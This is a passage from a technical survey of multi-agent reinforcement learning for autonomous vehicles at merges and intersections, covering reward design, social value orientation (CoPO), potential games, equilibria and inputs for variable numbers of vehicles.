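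Negative rewards carry their own risk, because a crash can end a vehicle's stay and with it any further penalties. Guo and colleagues subtract 0.5 from the reward per step for each vehicle below the minimum speed, and 5 for a collision. One second below that speed therefore reduces the reward as much as a collision does. If a crash removed the vehicle, crashing would lose less reward than spending two seconds in a queue. *Anti-Jerk On-Ramp Merging Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does not penalise elapsed time. The merging vehicle receives 1 for getting through and −1 for a collision, and a discount factor of 0.99 makes an earlier success worth more. A success after 25 seconds is worth only 0.08.

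An average-speed reward can also lead a policy to stop a car permanently. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated cars merging from a ramp onto a highway. They trained neural networks of different sizes to maximise mean velocity, then measured each policy against the real aim, which includes short commutes. The smaller networks let the controlled cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while the larger ones stopped them on the ramp. Stopping them raised mean velocity, because cars on the highway greatly outnumber those on the ramp, but made the mean commute much longer. In the same scene, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a car that stops indefinitely and blocks everyone behind it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses an adapted version of the scene as a test case.

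Suppose ten cars drive along the highway at 0.9 while one waits on the ramp. Their speeds add up to 9.0, an average of 0.82 across all eleven cars. If the car merges and all eleven drive at 0.8, the sum is 8.8 and the average is 0.80. Both scores are higher while the car waits, so switching from the average to the sum would not encourage the merge at that moment. A reward of −1 per step for every vehicle present would encourage it, because the waiting car subtracts a point at every step.

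Even a time penalty depends on which part of the road the designer measures. When Pan and colleagues measured velocity only near the merge, the policies again did badly on the real aim. A coordination zone restricts the measurement in the same way, because a queue outside the entrance adds no penalty. The on-ramp method *Z-Merge* (2025) penalises queues before the merge and in the acceleration lane, and adds a deadlock penalty that grows as a vehicle nears the end of that lane.

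### Discounting when vehicles start at different times

With one vehicle, discounting starts when the vehicle starts. With several, discounting can start at the beginning of the simulation, as in the sum and the average above, or when each vehicle enters, as in each vehicle's own return.

Suppose vehicle A entered 100 steps before vehicle B, and γ is 0.996. On the common clock, their rewards at any moment count equally. If a designer instead adds the vehicles' own returns, each discounted from that vehicle's entry, B's reward counts 1.49 times as much as A's, because A's has been discounted for 100 more steps. With γ = 0.99 the ratio is 2.73. A team that maximised this total would make vehicles near the exit brake for newcomers only because the newcomers arrived later.

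The common clock avoids this, and late arrivals still matter as much as other vehicles once they are there. A vehicle that enters after 100 seconds has a weight of only 0.018 when measured from the start. But a decision at that moment affects only later rewards, which all carry this same factor, so it cancels. The score measured from the start is still a poor measure of how late arrivals fared, because it gives them so little weight.

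Peng and colleagues considered the discount factor ambiguous when vehicles start at different times, so they removed it from the global objective of their method, Coordinated Policy Optimization (CoPO). The total stays finite without it because their simulations end after 1,000 steps. Their reward is mainly for progress towards the destination. Faster traffic earns a higher total because a new vehicle appears as soon as another finishes, so more distance is covered before the simulation ends. Without these replacements, the undiscounted total would depend little on speed.

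### CoPO: mixing in the neighbours' rewards

Peng and colleagues wanted to simulate traffic in which drivers pursue their own destinations but sometimes give way. They argued that vehicles would drive aggressively if each maximised only its own return, and that if all maximised the total return, some would sacrifice themselves for the group in ways no driver would. CoPO is meant to balance the two objectives.

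It borrows from social psychology the idea of social value orientation, the weight a person gives to others' outcomes relative to their own. In its basic form, as *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) explains outside the context of traffic, an agent has one weight for its own reward and another for the rewards of others. CoPO expresses both through a single angle φ:

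r^C = cos(φ) · r^own + sin(φ) · r^neighbours

The neighbours' reward is the average reward of the vehicles within ten metres. At φ = 0° a vehicle is selfish, at 90° it cares only about its neighbours, and at −90° it gains from their losses. Suppose that braking for a merging car lowers a vehicle's own reward from 0.9 to 0.5 and raises the neighbours' average from 0.2 to 0.8. Braking is worthwhile if 0.6 sin(φ) exceeds 0.4 cos(φ), which is true when φ is above about 34°.

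In a preliminary experiment on a simplified roundabout, Peng and colleagues trained vehicles with random angles between 0° and 90° and then tested them with one fixed angle for all. The success rate peaked at a particular angle. To avoid searching for it by hand, CoPO learns a normal distribution of angles along with the driving policy:

1. Each new vehicle draws an angle from the current distribution.
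2. The vehicles drive, and the algorithm records their own, neighbourhood and global rewards.
3. The algorithm updates the shared policy to increase the mixed reward r^C.
4. It estimates how slightly different angles would have changed that update, and shifts the distribution's mean and spread towards a higher global reward.

During training, the mean angle gradually rose from zero and the spread narrowed.

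### Splitting the total among the vehicles

The fourth step needs a global objective that the algorithm can calculate from each vehicle's data. Peng and colleagues start with the undiscounted sum of all rewards and split it. Let g_t be the average reward of the vehicles present at step t:

g_t = (1/|N_t|) Σ_{j ∈ N_t} r_{j,t}

The total reward at step t is |N_t| times g_t, which is the same as giving g_t to each vehicle present. Adding this up over time, and then grouping by vehicle instead of by step, gives

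Σ_t Σ_{j ∈ N_t} r_{j,t} = Σ_t Σ_{i ∈ N_t} g_t = Σ_i Σ_{t=k_i}^{m_i} g_t

The inner sum on the right is vehicle i's share, the average reward added up over its stay. If the vehicles at 0.9 and 0.3 are both on the road for one step and the fast one stays for a second, the slow vehicle's share is 0.6 and the fast vehicle's is 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. The shares add up to 2.1, which equals the sum of the totals for the two steps, 1.2 + 0.9.

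This identity is correct. Peng and colleagues also propose that the total is maximised when each vehicle maximises its share. That is true if one joint policy maximises every share at once, but such a policy may not exist. If each vehicle only does the best it can given what the others do, the proposition fails for two reasons.

Even when the shares are equal, vehicles that each maximise their own share can miss the highest team total. In the two-vehicle merge from the first section, the team earns 10 if the ramp vehicle yields and 8 if the main-road vehicle does. Suppose the main-road vehicle yields and the ramp vehicle goes, so each has a share of 4. If the main-road vehicle went too, they would crash and its share would be −50. If the ramp vehicle yielded too, its share would be 0. Neither vehicle can gain by changing its action alone, so the total can stay at 8 when 10 is possible.

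The other reason arises only when the number of vehicles changes. A vehicle can increase its share by staying longer. Suppose the slow vehicle can either leave after one step or slow down, cover the same distance in two steps, and hold up the fast vehicle behind it. (Let each step last a few seconds, so that the speed changes are possible.)

| | Slow vehicle leaves | Slow vehicle lingers |
|---|---|---|
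| Speeds in step 1 | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.9 and 0.2 |
| Speeds in step 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.1 |
| Slow vehicle's share | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Fast vehicle's share | 1.50 | 0.85 |
| Total | 2.10 | 1.70 |

Lingering raises the slow vehicle's share by 0.25 and lowers the total by 0.40. The proof fails here because it assumes that the total rises whenever one share rises. That holds only if the other shares stay the same, and here the fast vehicle's share falls by 0.65. A vehicle's share also omits rewards that others earn after it has left, even if its driving helped or hindered them.

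The error does limited damage in CoPO, because the vehicles learn to drive from the mixed reward. CoPO uses the shares only to adjust the mean and spread of the angles. But a designer who gave each vehicle its share as the reward to maximise could not rely on the proposition.

### What the CoPO experiments found

Peng and colleagues tested the method in five scenes in a driving simulator, MetaDrive. They trained each method eight times, for about a million steps per run. A vehicle succeeds if it reaches its destination without crashing or leaving the road. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the starting number of vehicles in brackets:

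| Scene | Own reward only | CoPO | Neighbours' reward only | Global reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout (40) | 70.8 | 73.7 | 65.7 | 0.0 |
| Intersection (30) | 60.5 | 79.0 | 66.8 | 0.0 |
| Tollgate (40) | 82.9 | 86.1 | 57.3 | 0.0 |
| Bottleneck (20) | 72.4 | 79.7 | 71.6 | 0.0 |
| Parking lot (10) | 61.1 | 65.0 | 6.3 | 0.0 |

CoPO did best in every scene, with by far the largest gain at the intersection, where vehicles most often have to settle who goes first. Learning the angles also helped, as success fell to 70.2% at the intersection and 60.5% at the tollgate when Peng and colleagues kept the angle distribution centred on zero.

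The zeros in the last column show that the vehicles failed to learn, not that the global objective is wrong. Peng and colleagues suggest that a vehicle can hardly detect the effect of its own actions in everyone's average reward. With 40 vehicles, its own reward has a weight of one fortieth in that average. The incentive to linger may have contributed, since a vehicle that never arrives keeps collecting the average, but they did not test this. The experiments are also weak evidence on whether to maximise the sum or the average of rewards, because vehicles that leave are replaced immediately and the number of active vehicles stays fairly steady.

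In *COIN*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) later measured a smaller benefit when they re-ran CoPO with its original code and settings in three of the scenes, again with eight training runs per method. In their own method, also called COIN, each vehicle maximises its own return plus its share of the total. COIN has a central critic with components that model how vehicles affect one another, and it compares the critic's estimate with a baseline that leaves out the vehicle's own action. It builds on TD3, a learning algorithm that reuses stored experience, whereas CoPO builds on PPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy.

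| Scene | PPO, own reward only | CoPO | TD3, own reward only | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 70.0 | 75.2 | 72.7 | 88.8 |
| Roundabout | 67.0 | 69.0 | 81.1 | 90.7 |
| Bottleneck | 71.5 | 70.6 | 87.9 | 96.3 |

CoPO beat selfish PPO by 5 points at the intersection in these runs, compared with 18 in the original experiment. Its advantage at the bottleneck disappeared. Selfish TD3 beat CoPO by 12 points at the roundabout and 17 at the bottleneck, so the learning algorithm mattered more there than including neighbours' rewards.

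A further test by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the shared objective alone does not explain COIN's success. Without the components that model interactions, COIN succeeded 67.6% of the time at the intersection and 80.1% at the roundabout, slightly less often than selfish TD3. Adding the total to a vehicle's objective apparently helped only when the critic could estimate the vehicle's contribution to it.

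Some of what these rewards are meant to achieve may not need a social objective. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports success rates of almost 100% in MetaDrive, with CoPO among the baselines. Its method imposes safety as a constraint, using barrier functions like those in the optimal control methods described earlier, and requires an approximate model of the vehicle.

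### Giving weight to human drivers

CoPO controls every vehicle in its main experiments. On a mixed road, a designer also has to decide whether to count HDVs in the objective. *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021) gives each CAV a weighted reward for its own driving performance, the performance of the other CAVs it can perceive ("cooperation"), and the interests of the human drivers around it ("sympathy"). A human driver's speed counts for more the closer the driver is to the CAV, and the sympathy part includes a bonus of 1 when a human-driven vehicle completes its merge.

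Toghi and colleagues designed a highway merge that no single vehicle could make possible by yielding. One CAV had to slow the traffic behind it while those in front sped up. They trained the CAVs for 15,000 episodes and tested them in 3,000 more, with a starting range four times as wide. When the merging vehicle was human-driven, it failed in most attempts if the CAVs were selfish or cooperated only with one another. It usually succeeded if they also had sympathy for human drivers. When the merging vehicle was a CAV, it failed more than half the time among selfish CAVs but merged almost every time among cooperative ones, even without sympathy.

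The CAVs learned to help those whose interests were included in their reward. But a bonus also directly rewarded the manoeuvre under test, so the results don't show that a general concern for others would have been enough. Toghi and colleagues acknowledge that this bonus depends on the scenario and suggest learning it from data.

They also varied the weights. Strongly sympathetic CAVs held back the traffic behind them until the merge was complete, while weakly sympathetic ones braked briefly and then overtook the merging vehicle. Traffic as a whole did best with weights between selfishness and extreme altruism. The best weights may depend on how busy the road is, because the rewards for other vehicles are added together. If a CAV gives every other CAV it can see the same weight as itself, its own performance makes up half the total with one other CAV in view and a tenth with nine. Weights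 that work in light traffic could therefore be too altruistic in a jam. CoPO avoids this by averaging over the neighbourhood, so the total weight on other vehicles does not grow with their number.

*SocialDriveGen* (2025), a method for generating traffic scenarios, represents a driver's concern for oneself and concern for others separately rather than with a single angle. A selfish driver has much concern for oneself and little for others, whereas a reckless driver has little of either. CoPO's formula cannot represent the reckless driver, because cos²(φ) + sin²(φ) = 1 means that the two weights cannot both be small. *SocialDriveGen* also points out that drivers generally cannot observe one another's goals, which limits realistic altruism to safety and comfort. CAVs can announce their intentions over V2X, so this objection applies mainly to how CAVs treat human drivers.

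Whether vehicles need concern for others seems to depend on the task. In a simulated choice between two routes, *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (2025) found that traffic reached the best solution faster when each vehicle's reward included its effect on the others. In *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2025) rewarded automated vehicles only for their own speed and let them choose lanes among human drivers. Both automated vehicles and human drivers benefited in various scenarios. Automated vehicles can follow one another more closely than human drivers do, so when the two kinds separate into groups, they use the road more efficiently and everyone can drive faster. Selfish vehicles failed in the merge that Toghi and colleagues studied, where some vehicles have to slow down to let another in.

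## What counts as a solution when vehicles have their own goals?

When each vehicle has its own reward, no single number defines the best joint policy. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium instead: a set of policies from which no player can gain by departing alone. In a Markov game, the joint policy π* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every vehicle i, every state s and every alternative policy π_i,

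V_i(s; π_i*, π_{−i}*) ≥ V_i(s; π_i, π_{−i}*)

Here V_i is vehicle i's expected return, and π_{−i}* stands for the policies of all the other vehicles. When those policies are fixed, vehicle i faces an ordinary MDP, so in equilibrium each vehicle drives optimally in the MDP that the other vehicles' policies define. In an ε-equilibrium, no vehicle can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy.

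*Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) restates a 1964 theorem that a game with finitely many players, states and actions and a discount factor below 1 has at least one equilibrium in which each player chooses actions based only on the current state. The players may have to randomise. The theorem can cover a road with arrivals and departures if the pool of CAVs is finite, because dummy states turn the open game into one with a fixed list of players. But it assumes that every vehicle sees the full state.

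### Two equilibria at one merge

The merge from the first section shows why an equilibrium may not settle what to do. Split each team payoff between main-road vehicle A and ramp vehicle B, with A's share first:

| | B: Go | B: Yield |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Go** | −50, −50 | 8, 2 |
| **A: Yield** | 1, 7 | 0, 0 |

A going and B yielding is an equilibrium, because A would lose 8 by yielding too and B would lose 52 by going too. The reverse, in which A yields and B goes, is also an equilibrium. A prefers the first and B the second. If each acts on its own preference, both go and they crash, while if each defers to the other's, both yield and neither moves.

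In a third equilibrium, A goes with probability 7/59 and B with probability 8/59. The vehicles then crash 1.6% of the time and together earn 0.37 on average, compared with 10 or 8 in the other two equilibria.

Ozdaglar and colleagues note that players find it hard to settle on one of several equilibria by reasoning alone, though experiments suggest that people often reach one after repeated play with feedback. Two cars at a merge may meet only once, so they need either an existing convention, such as a right-of-way rule or a habit learned in training, or a way to choose an equilibrium by V2X message when they meet.

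### Games with a common potential

Finding even one equilibrium can be difficult, because each vehicle's improvement changes the problem for the others and learning may go round in circles. This cannot happen in a Markov potential game. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define it by a single function Φ that satisfies, for every vehicle, every state and every pair of policies π_i and π_i′,

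V_i(s; π_i, π_{−i}) − V_i(s; π_i′, π_{−i}) = Φ(s; π_i, π_{−i}) − Φ(s; π_i′, π_{−i})

When one vehicle alone changes its policy, the potential function changes by the same amount as that vehicle's payoff. The merge has a potential function that equals 8 when only A goes, 7 when only B goes, 0 when both yield and −44 when both go. If A is going and B switches from Yield to Go, B's payoff falls by 52, and so does the potential, from 8 to −44.

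Leonardos and colleagues proved that a Markov potential game always has an equilibrium in which no vehicle randomises its actions, and that the vehicles can find an equilibrium if each one repeatedly adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its own return. The number of updates needed to reach an ε-equilibrium is at most proportional to 1/ε² with exact gradients, and to 1/ε⁶ with gradients estimated from sampled driving. The bound for exact gradients is also proportional to the number of states and to 1/(1 − γ)⁵, which is ten billion at γ = 0.99. The proof therefore guarantees that learning will reach an approximate equilibrium, but does not guarantee that it will do so in a practical time. It covers policies stored as tables of action probabilities, not neural networks.

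The outcome of learning depends on the vehicles' initial policies. At the merge, if vehicles A and B each start by going half the time and learn in small updates, they end with A going and B yielding. If B instead starts by going 60% of the time, they end with B going and A yielding, which is the outcome with the lower potential.

Even the outcome with the highest potential may be bad for everyone. Suppose each of two CAVs can close the gap in front of it, which raises its own reward by 1 and lowers the other's by 3. Closing a gap raises the potential by 1 whatever the other CAV does, so the potential is highest when both close their gaps. Each then gets −2, whereas both would get 0 if they left the gaps open.

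A game can also have a potential in every state but none overall. In an example by Leonardos and colleagues, agent A receives 2 at every step in state 0 and agent B receives 2 at every step in state 1, whatever they do. Their actions matter only because the state changes when the two choose differently. A wants to stay in state 0 and B wants to leave it, so if either commits to an action, the other can choose one that thwarts it. Similarly, two drivers may agree about every immediate reward but compete for the position that brings future ones. *An α-potential game framework for N-player dynamic games* (2024) starts from the observation that most dynamic games are not Markov potential games.

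### Yan and Liu's conditions for driving rewards

Huiwen Yan and Mushuang Liu looked for driving rewards that guarantee a potential. In *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, they require vehicle i's reward to have the form

r_i = α_i r_i^self(s_i, a_i) + Σ_{j≠i} β_ij r_ij(s_i, a_i, s_j, a_j)

Yan and Liu require each vehicle's reward to be the sum of two parts. The first depends only on the vehicle's own state and action, such as a penalty for hard braking. The second adds up terms for each pair that includes the vehicle, and each term must be the same for both vehicles (r_ij = r_ji), such as an equal penalty for a collision. They also require that a vehicle's next state depend only on its own current state and action. The potential is then the sum of the first parts for all vehicles plus every pair term, counted once per pair. If these conditions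 hold, there is an equilibrium in which no vehicle randomises its actions, and gradient learning converges to such an equilibrium.

The theorem needs two further restrictions that its statement leaves out. The first is that the weights must be symmetric. The earlier version, *Markov Potential Game Construction and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Liu, 2025), used a single β for all vehicles. The 2026 version allows a separate β_ij for each vehicle and neighbour, but the potential contains only one weight per pair, so β_ij must equal β_ji. If cautious drivers differ only in multiplying all their pair weights by a positive factor of their own, dividing each driver's reward by that factor restores the symmetry. Leonardos and colleagues call such a game a weighted potential game, and their convergence result still applies. This repair does not work in general for drivers who are cautious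 towards some neighbours and careless towards others.

The other, more serious restriction is that the proof assumes the paths of the other vehicles stay the same when one vehicle changes its actions. That follows from the equations of motion only if the other vehicles do not react. Suppose car A brakes gently and loses 0.1 in comfort. Car B behind it brakes too as the gap shrinks, and loses 0.3. The potential includes both cars' comfort and falls by 0.4, but A's own return falls by only 0.1, so the two changes no longer match.

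The result therefore requires policies that depend only on the vehicle's own state. *Markov Population Potential Game* (2026) lists this as one of three independence conditions in earlier work. But the network that Yan and Liu tested takes as inputs the distance and relative speed of the cars in front and behind.

A weaker guarantee holds when the change in the potential only approximates a vehicle's gain from changing its policy alone. *Markov α-Potential Games* (2023) defines α as the largest difference between the two. No policy change can raise the potential above its maximum, so at that maximum no vehicle can gain more than α by changing its policy alone. Every finite Markov game has some such α, but the guarantee is useful only if α is small. Because α can depend on the number of players, a value calculated for six vehicles may not hold for twelve.

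### Which ordinary rewards fit, and what happens when vehicles enter

Several common features of driving models violate the conditions:

| Feature | Fits? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for missing a desired speed | yes | depends on one vehicle only |
| Equal near-collision penalty for both vehicles | yes | same term for both |
| Tailgating penalty for the rear vehicle only | no | the pair's terms differ |
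| Own speed divided by the number of active CAVs | no | depends on everyone's presence |
| HDVs that follow a car-following rule | no | their next state depends on the car ahead |
| Removing both cars after a crash | no | one car's action changes the other's next state |

A "no" means that the theorem doesn't apply, although the game might still have a potential for another reason. A reward for a neighbour's speed is one way to express concern for others, as in CoPO. If no vehicle reacts to any other, a CAV cannot change that speed, so the reward cannot affect how it drives.

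The theorem assumes a fixed number of vehicles. Dummy states for absent vehicles extend it to some open roads, with an absent vehicle getting a reward of zero and a pair's term set to zero unless both vehicles are present. The theorem's conditions still hold if arrivals do not depend on the traffic in the zone and each CAV leaves when its own position passes the end, but they fail if a slow car can block the entrance. The trained network cannot represent a tenth vehicle, because one of its inputs identifies the vehicle among exactly nine players.

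### What the forced-merge experiments found

Those nine players are a car on a ramp and eight cars in the single lane it must join, four ahead and four behind. Each chooses only its acceleration. The reward favours a speed of 15 m/s and gentle acceleration, and penalises small gaps and arriving at the merge point at the same time as another vehicle. Yan and Liu trained one shared network to maximise the total potential, using five random seeds. For comparison, they trained only the ramp car, among simulated drivers who used a car-following rule.

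Both policies were tested in 500 scenes with each of three kinds of surrounding traffic. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, is a measure of discomfort.

| Surrounding vehicles | Ramp car's training | Collisions | Speed (m/s) | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained policy | joint | 0 | 11.0 | 0.25 |
| | alone | 0 | 12.0 | 11.22 |
| Car-following rule | joint | 0 | 5.7 | 2.26 |
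| | alone | 0 | 9.7 | 9.76 |
| Constant speed | joint | 15.4 | 1.8 | 0.04 |
| | alone | 15.6 | 2.1 | 1.12 |

Joint training made the ride much smoother but slower. Yan and Liu report better safety as well, but in these tests the collision counts differ by only 0.2 in 500. Their evidence for safety is stronger in 100 scenes from recorded traffic on the I-80 motorway, where the jointly trained car had no collisions and the car trained alone averaged 3.6. The human drivers in the recording had none either and drove faster than both, at 7.9 m/s compared with 7.1 for the jointly trained car. But recorded traffic cannot respond to a merging car, so this test leaves out the interaction that the game is meant to capture.

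None of the tests shows that the learned policies form a Nash equilibrium. A direct check would be to retrain one vehicle while the other eight keep their policy, and measure whether that vehicle's return rises. Training one network on one shared number is also closer to teamwork than to a contest between selfish drivers.

### Leaders, coalitions and limited reasoning

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to an action and a follower responds. Hu and colleagues recommend this model when vehicles commit in a clear order, and the Nash equilibrium when the interaction is closer to simultaneous negotiation. If ramp vehicle B visibly commits to Go, A's best response is to yield, so B's commitment selects the equilibrium in which B earns 7.

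The main weakness is the model of the follower, which has to include intentions, preferences and reaction delay. If A responds with probability p and otherwise crashes into B, committing gives B an average reward of 7p − 50(1 − p). Letting A go first gives B a reward of 2, so committing is better for B only if A responds more than 91% of the time.

Coalitional games model which vehicles will cooperate and how they will divide the benefit. Hu and colleagues mention their use for platoons, where vehicles form temporary groups. Suppose any two of three lorries save 6 units of fuel by driving close together, while all three together save 8. Each pair must receive at least 6 units to have no reason to leave. Adding this up over the three pairs gives 18, which counts each lorry twice, so the group would need to save at least 9. It saves only 8, so some pair can do better by leaving, however the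 8 units are divided.

The weakness of bargaining on an open road is that it starts again whenever a vehicle enters or leaves. Eight CAVs can form 255 different groups, and a ninth raises the number to 511. The vehicles also need a way to enforce the deal, and human drivers have not agreed to it.

Level-k reasoning drops the assumption that everyone reasons all the way to an equilibrium. A level-0 driver follows a simple habit, a level-1 driver assumes the others are level 0, a level-2 driver assumes they are level 1, and so on. People seem to stop after a few steps. Ozdaglar and colleagues describe a game in which students choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, but in experiments the average was around 30. If level-0 players average 50, level-1 players choose 33 and level-2 players choose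 22.

If level-0 drivers at the merge simply go, level-1 drivers yield, and level-2 drivers go because they expect the other driver to yield. A level-1 and a level-2 driver merge smoothly, but two level-1 drivers both wait and two level-2 drivers crash. A CAV that uses this model has to judge a stranger's level within a few seconds, and misjudging it by one level can turn a safe action into a collision.

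### CoopDistill: an equilibrium as a starting point

An equilibrium can also serve as a first draft that learning improves. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CoopDistill*, combine a potential-game planner with a learned policy for merges, roundabouts and intersections. Every half second, the method makes a joint decision in four steps:

1. The planner keeps each CAV on its current path and chooses accelerations for the next four seconds that maximise a common potential.
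2. The learned policy proposes corrections to each CAV's acceleration, its arrival time at the next conflict point, and its path, which may shift sideways by up to 3 metres.
3. A simulator predicts the next three seconds for both the original plan and the corrected one.
4. The vehicles use the corrected plan if the prediction shows no collision involving a CAV, no breach of the road or motion limits, no new collision among HDVs, and at least as much progress. Otherwise they follow the planner.

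The equilibrium in the first step is modest. Fang and colleagues hold the terms for interaction between vehicles fixed while the planner solves the problem, so each CAV's modelled payoff depends only on its own accelerations. Each CAV maximises its own payoff within its own limits, and no other vehicle's choice changes which accelerations are best for it. The vehicles coordinate through the fixed terms, which favour one vehicle over another near a conflict point, and through rules about where to stop.

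The policy first learns to imitate corrections that did well in short simulations. It then trains on a shared team reward with MAPPO, which uses a central critic. The share of training scenes drawn from the 32 out of 120 that the planner handled worst grows from a quarter to a half.

Fang and colleagues tested each type of road in 480 episodes, with CAVs making up 25% to 100% of the traffic. An episode succeeds if every vehicle gets through without a collision or other violation. Delay is in seconds, and vehicles that don't finish count as waiting until the deadline.

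| Scene | Planner alone: success, delay | MAPPO alone: success, delay | CoopDistill: success, delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 86.9%, 13.7 | 100%, 12.9 | 100%, 10.3 |
| Roundabout | 71.7%, 30.0 | 97.1%, 23.5 | 98.8%, 21.8 |
| Intersection | 86.9%, 11.5 | 78.5%, 11.8 | 89.0%, 10.6 |

CoopDistill had no collisions involving a CAV in these 1,440 episodes. MAPPO by itself had none at the merge or the roundabout, but had a collision rate of 0.8% at the intersection. Simpler methods were sometimes competitive. First-come-first-served also cleared every merge, though with a delay of 15.9 seconds. A Q-learning method had a shorter delay of 20.0 seconds at the roundabout.

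The equilibrium's contribution is less clear. On a separate set of 136 scenes, the planner alone succeeded 80.7% of the time and full CoopDistill 94.4%. A version that requested accelerations and paths directly, without learning corrections or concentrating on hard scenes, still reached 91.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on those two features. But this version also received the planner's solution and could fall back on it, so the comparison does not show what would happen without an equilibrium.

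Fang and colleagues report only one training seed for the main intersection model and for each ablation run, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The intersection comparison is also biased against the planner, because they picked test scenes that it had failed or completed slowly. In every scene, all vehicles are present at the start, and after that vehicles only leave. Fang and colleagues leave continuous arrivals, uncertain human responses and communication delays to future work.

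### One team reward, or one for each owner?

A single team reward settles which equilibrium is best. At the merge, the team earns 10 if A goes first and 8 if B does, so A going first is better for the team. A shared reward also simplifies the theory. Leonardos and colleagues point out that a game in which everyone receives the same reward is always a Markov potential game, with the team's return as its potential. This holds for rewards of any shape and for policies that react to other vehicles, so the restrictions on Yan and Liu's theorem don't apply. Even with a shared reward, learning can still settle on B going first.

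The objection is that cars have owners, whose interests can conflict with the team's. In the example with the gaps, the team does best if both cars leave their gaps open, but either owner would gain 1 by installing software that closes their car's gap. Hu and colleagues describe the same conflict at merges and intersections, where every vehicle that protects its own progress makes traffic worse for all. They argue that appeals to the common good are not enough and that cooperation needs rewards, constraints or protocols that researchers can test in traffic. A company that runs a whole fleet can impose a team reward. Getting private owners to adopt the same policy would take a legal rule or a payment that makes up for what they sacrifice.

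Human drivers do not share the team's reward, and they can learn to exploit how the CAVs behave. If CAVs on the main road always let ramp traffic in, a human driver on the ramp does better by not yielding, since going earns 7 and waiting earns 2. Once enough drivers learn this, the CAVs face different traffic from what they trained on.

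## How can a neural network handle a changing number of vehicles?

An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. Its first layer multiplies each input by weights that belong to that input alone. If four numbers describe each vehicle, a network built for three vehicles has weights for 12 inputs and none for a fourth vehicle. The number of outputs can also depend on the number of vehicles. A central controller that scores every joint action needs 729 outputs for three CAVs and 6,561 for four.

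The order of the inputs also matters. Swapping two neighbours in the list changes nothing on the road, but the network multiplies their data by different weights and may choose a different action. *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic* (Leurent and Mercat, 2019) therefore requires a policy to be permutation invariant, meaning that the order of the inputs does not affect its output. A network could learn this from examples, but 14 neighbours can be listed in about 87 billion different orders.

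### Three places where the number matters

The number of vehicles affects the policy, the central critic and the reward in different ways:

| Part of the method | What changes when a CAV enters |
|---|---|
| A vehicle's own policy | There may be one more neighbour to observe, but the nine actions stay the same |
| Central critic | There is one more observation, and often one more action, to evaluate |
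| Reward | A sum gains a term, and an average gets a larger divisor |

Solving one of the problems caused by a changing number of vehicles may leave the others unsolved. Parameter sharing gives every new CAV a policy, because each runs a copy of the same network, but that network still needs a way to take in an extra neighbour. A critic that accepts any number of vehicles can still estimate badly if the reward is summed over vehicles, because the return for 20 vehicles may be four times the return for five, far outside the range used in training.

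A limit on the policy's inputs restricts what a vehicle can take into account on the road, while a limit on the critic's size restricts only training, because the vehicles drive without the critic afterwards.

### Slots and padding

The simplest solution is to reuse a fixed number of slots, as described earlier. *Autonomous Ramp Merge Maneuver Based on Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Action Space* (2018) uses one slot. When the controlled vehicle has merged, another starts at the beginning of the ramp and takes over the slot. The network controls only one vehicle at a time, so it cannot coordinate two.

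With several slots, the algorithm has to split a slot's data whenever one vehicle replaces another in it. Suppose each vehicle has its own reward and CAV 7 takes over slot 2 from CAV 1. If the algorithm treats the slot's data as one continuous journey, it credits CAV 1's last action with CAV 7's rewards.

Empty slots must be padded, or filled with dummy values. One method adds a flag that marks each slot as occupied or empty, as *Autonomous Highway Merging in Mixed Traffic Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does for five neighbours. Another fills the slot with an imaginary car that poses no danger. *Dynamic Input for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues, 2019) places this car at the edge of the sensors' range and gives it the same speed as the deciding vehicle. In *A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), if a merging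 vehicle has no car ahead, the imaginary one is 100 metres in front with a closing speed of zero.

The invented car works for a policy because the policy should choose the same action if a real car were in that position. It works less well for a critic that predicts a summed team reward, because that reward depends on how many real cars are present.

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues tested how padding affects learning on a task much simpler than driving. A network had to compute the average of up to ten numbers between 0.25 and 0.75. They filled the unused places with zeros, shuffled the list, and trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 32 units. A second network used attention, which is explained below, and received only the numbers that were present. They repeated each training run 20 times. The padded network learned more slowly when more places could be empty, so lists of 2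 to 10 numbers took longer than lists of 8 to 10. The attention network learned much faster, and the range of lengths affected it less.

Part of the difference comes from the arithmetic. If all ten numbers are always present, a single layer can compute the average by multiplying each number by a tenth and adding the results. If exactly three are always missing, each weight becomes a seventh. But if the count varies, the network has to work out the count and divide by it, which is hard for layers that multiply by fixed weights, add, and set negative values to zero. Cohen and colleagues found that the task became much easier when every list had the same number of dummies. Dummy values of −1 and 1 worked about as well as 0, but 0.4 made the task impossible to solve because it could also be one of the actual numbers in the list. However, the test favours attention because their attention network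 ends by averaging its internal values, which is close to the operation it had to learn.

A mask is a list that marks which entries are real. Training code can use it to skip absent vehicles when updating the policy, and an attention layer can use it to give them zero weight. An ordinary critic still has a maximum number of inputs, even with a mask.

### Nearest neighbours and grids

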